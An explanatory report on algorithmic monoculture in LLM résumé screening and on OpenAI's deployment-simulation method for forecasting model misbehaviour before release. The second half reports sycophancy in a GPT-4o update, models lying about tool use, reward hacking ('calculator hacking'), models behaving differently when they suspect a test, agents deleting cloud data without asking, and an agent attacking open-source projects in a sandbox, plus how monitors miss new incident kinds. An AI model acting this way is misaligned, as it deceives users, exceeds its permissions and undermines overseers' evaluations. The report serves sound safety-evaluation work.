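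But the 0.3% baseline assumes that employers choose at random. The résumés came from three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting and finance), and all the employers in a simulated market advertised the same job, so careful recruiters working independently would also have rejected many of the same people. The gap between 0.3% and 20% therefore includes sensible agreement as well as shared mistakes. As with test questions, how much overlap counts as excessive depends on the baseline.

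Human ratings of 450 of the résumé-job pairs give a rough idea of how much the models share mistakes. For two typical models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. That probably overstates how much they share mistakes, because an unusual human rating makes every model seem to deviate in the same direction.

Kim and colleagues compared five kinds of market:

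- every employer uses the same model
- each employer uses a random model from one company
- each employer uses one of the five companies' latest models
- each employer uses a random one of the 20 models
- each employer ranks the applicants at random

The exclusion rate was highest in the first market and lowest in the last. Using several models instead of one lowered the rate considerably. The choice of models mattered much less, since the rate was only slightly higher with models from one company or with the latest models than with a random mixture.

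Bone and colleagues used a looser definition, counting an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose that applicant less than half the time. If the models' preferences were independent and evenly divided, this would happen to about 1% of applicants. The actual rate was 5.6% for the pre-trained models and 17.3% for the finished ones. Among the eight groups, it ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% for the pre-trained models and from 12.2% to 21.7% for the finished ones. The finished models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

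These rates don't predict how many people would find no work, because each applicant competed with only one other. When Bone and colleagues had the models rate applicants one at a time, the finished models excluded between 47% and 55% of each group, so the overall level depends heavily on the test design. The gap between the most and least excluded groups was more stable, at about 8 to 10 percentage points in both tests, and the groups again differed mainly by age.

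### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They prove that it can harm employers even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

Sharing an algorithm can make firms less likely to hire the best applicant, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own ranking. For example, two firms hire one person each, in random order, from eleven applicants, one of whom is excellent. Each firm's own ranking puts the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, either method puts that applicant in a random lower place. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, so the excellent applicant gets a job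 with probability 0.7 + 0.3/10 = 0.73. If both use their own rankings, the probability is about 0.75, because the second firm's separate ranking gives the excellent applicant another chance if the first firm hires someone else.

Neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. A firm hires the excellent applicant 36.5% of the time if both firms use the algorithm, but 32.6% of the time if it alone goes back to its own judgement. Each firm therefore makes the best choice for itself, and both end up slightly worse off than if the algorithm didn't exist.

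The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a later theoretical paper, calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

Overall welfare can hide harm to particular applicants, which is the subject of Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*. They extend the idea of monoculture to algorithms that are merely similar, and divide the observed rate of failure by every decision-maker by the rate expected from independent decisions:

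$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ decision-makers fail the person})}{\prod_{j=1}^{k}\Pr(\text{decision-maker } j \text{ fails a person})}$$

A value of 1 means no excess. Kim and colleagues' simulation would score about 63 (20% divided by 0.32%). In experiments on three data sets, sharing training data reliably made models fail the same people more often. Building several systems on the same pre-trained model had mixed effects, depending on how the developer adapted it. Evaluators therefore have to measure how much two hiring tools' failures overlap, because they can't infer it from a common origin alone.

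### The case that applicants gain

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, object that this theory ignores the number of jobs. If 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs and employers fill them all, 500 people go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Sharing one only changes who those people are.

In their model, successful applicants are better off under monoculture. An applicant who scores high at one firm scores just as high everywhere, gets offers from every firm, and can take the best one. With independent evaluations, offers are spread over more people, who more often have to accept a firm they prefer less. But strong applicants run a greater risk of getting nothing under monoculture, because an unluckily low score counts against them at every firm. When many firms evaluate independently, the best applicants get almost all the jobs, if very large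 evaluation errors are rare enough.

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by giving each of 30 simulated employers one job to fill from the 60 applicants. As predicted, applicants who found a job got their preferred employers most often when every employer used the same model. Sending many applications also helped less in that case. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job when all employers used one model, but seven times as likely when employers chose at random. This makes monoculture fairer to people who can't apply widely.

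Among the markets with language models, employers were worst at matching the applicants whom people had rated highest when they all used a single model. They did best with the latest models, even though those models' choices overlapped more than those of a random mixture, so the greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

Peng and Garg's argument is compatible with the 20% exclusion rate because the argument concerns jobs and the rate concerns interviews. As Peng and Garg acknowledge, their argument does not address group bias. If employers' models all favour younger applicants, the number of people without jobs can stay the same while more of them are older.

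Hedden and Raghavan (2026) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm is more likely than separate ones to leave every member of a group without a job if every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, but less likely if none does. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all decisions come from one algorithm. The objection they find most convincing is that a shared algorithm may never receive evidence that it has underrated someone, because no employer hires the people it ranks low.

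Their analysis of groups concerns complete exclusion, whereas the age bias in Bone and colleagues' audit is a moderate penalty in every model. Using different models offers little protection against such a penalty. Older applicants would benefit if employers switched from GLM to Qwen, but not if ten employers used ten different models that all had GLM's bias.

### Evidence from real applications

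*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) examines 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each job, a classifier compared an applicant's play with that of the employer's current staff and either recommended the applicant or didn't. The study provides rare data on the same people's results at several employers, though the classifiers aren't language models.

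Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none of them. The classifiers rejected about 42% of applications on average. If the ten decisions were independent, only about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected for all ten jobs at that rate. Total rejection was also significantly more common than chance would produce under a more careful baseline that used each job's own rejection rate.

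Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that study were consistent with independent decisions. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor, because the earlier study designed its applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so independent employers would also reject some of them repeatedly. The researchers had no separate measure of how good their applicants were.

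They also reran 939 applicants through 495 of the classifiers. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. But people apply for only a few jobs. When the simulated applicants chose among jobs that had attracted similar people, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The same data show how combining results across jobs can hide a bias. American regulators treat a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs, the classifiers recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When each job was tested separately, 10.6% of the jobs failed for Black applicants, and these jobs received 26%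 of all applications from Black applicants.

### What an audit of one tool leaves out

A paired audit measures the bias of one model, but the harm in the job market also depends on how many employers use it. If model $m$ has bias $\beta_m$ and handles a share $s_m$ of applications, the average bias that applicants face is

$$\bar\beta = \sum_m s_m\beta_m$$

GLM's bias of −13 points would contribute −0.65 points if it handled 5% of applications. A model with a bias of −1 point would contribute the same amount if it handled 65%. A developer whose model is likely to become widely used therefore has reason to correct even a small bias.

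Unlike the average, the exclusion rate depends on whether the models reject the same people. Suppose ten employers each reject 50% of younger applicants and 55% of older ones. If their decisions are independent, all ten reject about 0.1% of younger applicants and 0.25% of older ones. If their decisions are identical, all ten reject 50% and 55%. The gap between the age groups is about 0.15 points in the first case and 5 points in the second, even though each employer's bias is the same. A developer can't know its model's market share before release, but it can measure how much the model's rejections overlap with those of rival models by giving them all the same résumés.

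Bias-audit law mostly covers one tool at a time. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, a summary of the law's implementing rule, describes annual audits that compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. That list doesn't include age, so all ten models that Bone and colleagues tested could pass such an audit without being checked for age bias, their most consistent bias.

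The city's rules let a vendor give the auditor combined data from several employers, but this does not reveal total rejection. The official example appears to merge all the applications before calculating the ratios, which could hide the differences between jobs that Bommasani and colleagues found. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them.

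Other laws have the same gap. American federal guidance applies the four-fifths test to each job at a single employer. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk by default and places duties on the companies that provide and use each system. To calculate an exclusion rate, a regulator would have to follow the same applicants from one employer to another. The annual staff reports that large American employers file don't allow this, because they contain only anonymous totals. Hiring vendors often hold records that would make this possible. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies use their investigative powers to get these records and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

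## Estimating before release how often a behaviour will appear

A developer who finds a fault before release has to decide whether it matters, which depends largely on how many users will encounter it. OpenAI badly misjudged this with a GPT-4o update in 2025, and has since developed a way to forecast how often a fault will appear by replaying old conversations with the new model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

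OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT‑4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks the company had run before the launch.

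- Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results.
- Safety tests looked mainly for direct harm that a malicious user could cause.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it.

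None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few testers were uneasy about the update, but the company launched it because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was especially unsuited to catching this fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also partly measured the model by thumbs ratings. If users reward agreement, training on their ratings will make a model more sycophantic, and a test that uses the same ratings will count that change as an improvement.

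By Sunday, April 27, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and decided that problems with personality, deception or reliability could block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to let users opt in to an "alpha" phase to try some models early and give feedback.

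A sycophancy test can show that a new model is worse than the old one on the test's prompts, but not how often users will notice the sycophancy. Developers usually choose difficult prompts, and the failure rate on those can be a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report both rates for GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The model failed on 16.9% of OpenAI's difficult prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real conversations, however, disallowed sexual content was about eight times as common as disallowed violence, at 110 replies per 100,000 compared with 14.

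### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Deployment simulation*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, estimates the rate in ordinary use directly. It has five steps.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write a new reply to that message.
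3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any important ones to the list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each behaviour on the list. An AI judge then labels every new reply, and the share with the behaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

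If the judge finds a behaviour in $K$ of $n$ replies, the forecast is

$$\hat r = \frac{K + \tfrac12}{n + 1}$$

Adding 0.5 to the number of cases keeps the forecast above zero even when no cases are found. With 24 cases in 200,000 replies, the forecast is about 12 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the reasoning versions of four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

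The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release. After release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the real rates. The main results use this second set, so those forecasts were blind but not strictly pre-release.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer first wants to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. For the kinds of content that OpenAI also tests with difficult prompts, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the difficult prompts correctly predicted seven (54%).

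Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong. On the other ten changes, deployment simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. Deployment simulation therefore has a clear advantage where a fixed test has become too easy, but these results give little evidence of one elsewhere. Across all 20 behaviours, it got the direction of large changes right 84% of the time.

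The size of a rate is harder to predict. The median forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was off by a factor of 1.5. An error that large would turn a true rate of 10 per 100,000 into a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The table shows, in cases per 100,000 replies, some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the real rates for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

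| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts would have been very useful, but the last two would have reassured OpenAI about behaviours that were about to become roughly three times as common. Emotional reliance is also one of the tracked behaviours closest to the GPT-4o problem.

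Forecasting that nothing will change takes much less work than deployment simulation. The simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average, so Williams and colleagues found no support for their main hypothesis. They point out that it was more accurate on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison is biased towards the simulation, because a forecast of no change is certain to be wrong by at least that factor on those behaviours, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which ones they will be. But a forecast of no change can never predict an increase, so a developer has reason to run the simulation even if its average error is no smaller.

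To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If $r(A \to B)$ is the rate when model $A$ answers messages from conversations with model $B$, the ratio of forecast to reality splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_{\text{actual}}} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_{\text{actual}}}$$

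The first factor measures the effect of using conversations from the older model. The second measures how far the simulation differs from the real ChatGPT, for example because the simulation's search tool behaves differently. Most of the largest errors came from the second factor. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have fallen from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because a developer can improve the simulation more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

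Later results suggest that the software has improved, but they don't yet establish that the forecasts have. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI reported that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. But the company had changed the simulation so much since forecasting GPT-5.5's rates that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with the actual rates. To build a track record, a developer has to keep the old method running long enough to score its forecasts.

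### Calculator hacking

The third step, searching for unlisted behaviour, has succeeded once so far. It revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this *calculator hacking* and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Williams and colleagues ran their automated search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found that the search would have revealed the habit before launch. The old conversations didn't need to contain examples, because the new model produced the behaviour when it answered ordinary messages. They knew of no other significant new form of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period that the search could have missed. But finding one fairly common habit in retrospect is weak evidence of how well the search would find rarer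 or subtler ones.

Calculator hacking also had the worst forecast in the table, with the GPT-5.4 estimate too low by a factor of 21. A method can therefore find a behaviour and still misjudge how often it will appear. GPT-5.6's simulation contained no calculator hacking. That may well be accurate, but given the GPT-5.4 error, a developer should confirm such a result in real use.

### Whether the model recognises the test

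A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of the items in several conventional test sets. The misclassified real conversations mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

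GPT-5.2 sometimes spontaneously considered that someone might be testing its alignment. This suspicion appeared explicitly in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of tests for scheming.

The contrast with conventional tests partly reflects the choice of tests, many of which contained obvious clues that they were tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". OpenAI notes that many of its tests already use real conversations and don't have this problem. The comparison between simulated and real conversations is closer and matters more for forecasting, and the result for GPT-5.2 is reassuring.

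### Agents with simulated tools

As well as replying, an AI agent may run hundreds of commands that read files, change code or send data over a network. Replaying a task on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, and the files may have changed since the original task.

Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the result of each command. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only versions of network services. If the agent repeated a command from the original run, it could get the same result, including any temporary failure.

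In a test of realism, a judge model compared a real and a simulated run of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time with all of them. A perfect simulation would be picked 50% of the time. But the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so the judge could have missed flaws in the simulator's output.

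The score has been lower with newer models and judges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 42.6% for Astra. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 employee tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted 34 serious incidents with Astra and 73 with Sol. These were actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

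Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a difference, but Astra's suspicion that it was being tested could. Its chain of thought showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious incidents than Sol. This makes suspicion a less likely explanation, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

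The simulation was also checked once against real use. It had predicted that Sol would take more serious unauthorised actions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of Sol.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors, who have no access to a company's private conversations, can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had agreed to make public in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Five newer OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to every conversation, and a judge checked these replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

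The resulting forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate 95% of the time. If WildChat gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could therefore be from about 1 to 110. This is precise enough to tell common faults from rare ones, since the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, but most changes between successive models were far smaller than a factor of 11.

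In Williams and colleagues' tests with three of the models, estimates based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than chance. These estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private conversations.

Most WildChat conversations are short and don't involve tools. For six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or promising to continue a task in the background, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for other behaviours. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought, but this limitation mattered less. Hiding the chain of thought from the judge increased the average error for deception and similar behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though it made concealed uncertainty much harder to measure.

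Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the prompts with 15 models from four companies. Their ranking of the models closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, for the 11 models in both (rank correlation 0.97). But nobody has compared WildChat forecasts with real rates for models from companies other than OpenAI. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies'.

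### Behaviour too rare to appear in the sample

Even a perfect simulation can miss a behaviour because the sample is too small. If a behaviour has a true rate of $p$, the probability that $n$ independent replies contain no case of it is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a count of zero, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

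If 200,000 replies contain no failures, the true rate could still be 3 in 200,000, or 15,000 failures in a billion messages. The table shows what a sample of this size would reveal at other rates.

| True rate | Expected cases in the sample | Chance of seeing at least one | Cases in a billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 86% | 10,000 |
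| 1 in 1 million | 0.2 | 18% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 2% | 100 |

Measuring a change in a behaviour's rate takes more than one case. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a rate has doubled, a developer needs about 23 expected cases from the old model and 46 from the new one. With 200,000 replies from each, the old rate must be at least 11 or 12 per 100,000. Extremism, self-harm and the reinforcement of delusions were all rarer than this in GPT-5.2.

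The limit is higher if the judge misses true cases. If it recognises only a share $s$ of them, a count of zero rules out only rates above $3/(sn)$, so a judge that misses half doubles the possible 15,000 cases to 30,000. The judge can also flag replies wrongly. If it does so for one reply in 10,000, it will produce 20 false cases in 200,000 replies, enough to hide a real behaviour that occurs twice. People therefore have to read the flagged replies when the behaviour is rare.

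One solution is to replay more of the conversations where the behaviour is likely and then correct for the imbalance. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations about mental health, and these are 1% of all conversations. The overall rate is one in a million, so a random sample of 200,000 conversations would probably contain no cases. A sample of 100,000 mental-health conversations would contain about ten, and multiplying their rate by 1% gives the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest such *stratified sampling* for future versions. It works only if the developer knows which kinds of conversation are likely to produce the behaviour.

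### What a replay leaves out

Even if the updated GPT-4o had flattered users in only one reply in 20, a few hundred replayed messages would have been enough to show it, provided that someone had asked the judge to count flattery. Similarly, a replay would have counted goblins only if they had been on the list or the open-ended search had picked them out.

A judge can detect a fault that its instructions don't list but rate it too low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of the monitor that rates coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI took real incidents rated 3 and removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of them at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. Human reviewers mainly look at incidents rated 3 or 4, so most incidents of a new kind would not have reached them. OpenAI said it was developing further checks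 to send reviewers unusual cases with lower ratings.

Another limitation is that past conversations may not match the ones people will have with the new model. People may bring different problems to a more capable model, or use a new feature that no old conversation contains. News and the school year also change what people ask. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this. The study also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, where people may behave differently.

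Old conversations can't show how a model will act in a situation users haven't yet created. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment that seemed to have been given internet access by accident. When Astra wasn't told whether internet access was allowed, it took malicious actions outside the task, such as attacking open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs, according to OpenAI. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the real-world rate is unclear. But a low rate on employees' ordinary tasks doesn't rule out a high rate on an unusual one.

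Finally, a replay covers only one reply. The earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model, and the replay ends before the user can respond. A model that flatters a user slightly in each reply could gradually persuade the user of something false, but a replay would show only the first of those replies. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, though they describe those experiments as preliminary. A simulated user also may not react as a person would.

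OpenAI separately tests long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. In the mental health tests, GPT-5.5's replies met OpenAI's rules 82% of the time, compared with 98.5% for GPT-5.4. Such tests can reveal a weakness that develops over a conversation, but the percentages don't predict how often real users will encounter it, because the simulated users are deliberately difficult.

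### Staged release

In a *staged release*, the developer gives a model to a small group first and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. These users hold real conversations of any length with the model and can adapt to it. If the developer assigns users to the old and new models at random, news and seasons affect both groups equally, so the comparison avoids the problem of outdated conversations. The disadvantage is that the model can harm the people using it.

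OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to nearly 200 early-access partners, and it restricted Astra's use even among its own staff before making the model more widely available inside the company. Staff can report subtle problems quickly, and a serious fault affects fewer people. In an undated account of models that work on long tasks, OpenAI says it paused internal use of one model after incidents and then turned the failures into new tests. But employees mostly give agents technical work, and volunteers aren't typical users either, so neither group provides a reliable estimate of how often a behaviour will appear in public use.

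Releasing a model first to a small random group of users can reveal behaviours that a replay of past messages is too small to detect. If a chatbot handles a billion messages a day, a release to 0.1% of users produces about a million messages in the first day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would appear about ten times in ten days, whereas a replay of 200,000 messages would probably miss it. The developer still has to recognise those ten cases, and the A/B test of GPT-4o shows that testing with real users helps little if the developer measures only whether they like the answers. A stage that lasts a few days can also miss harm that builds up over months.

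Forecasts make a staged release more useful because the developer can compare them with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of emotional reliance implied about 106 cases in a million replies, while the real rate implied about 321. A developer who had agreed beforehand to stop the release at 200 cases would have discovered the forecast error while 99.9% of users still had the old model.
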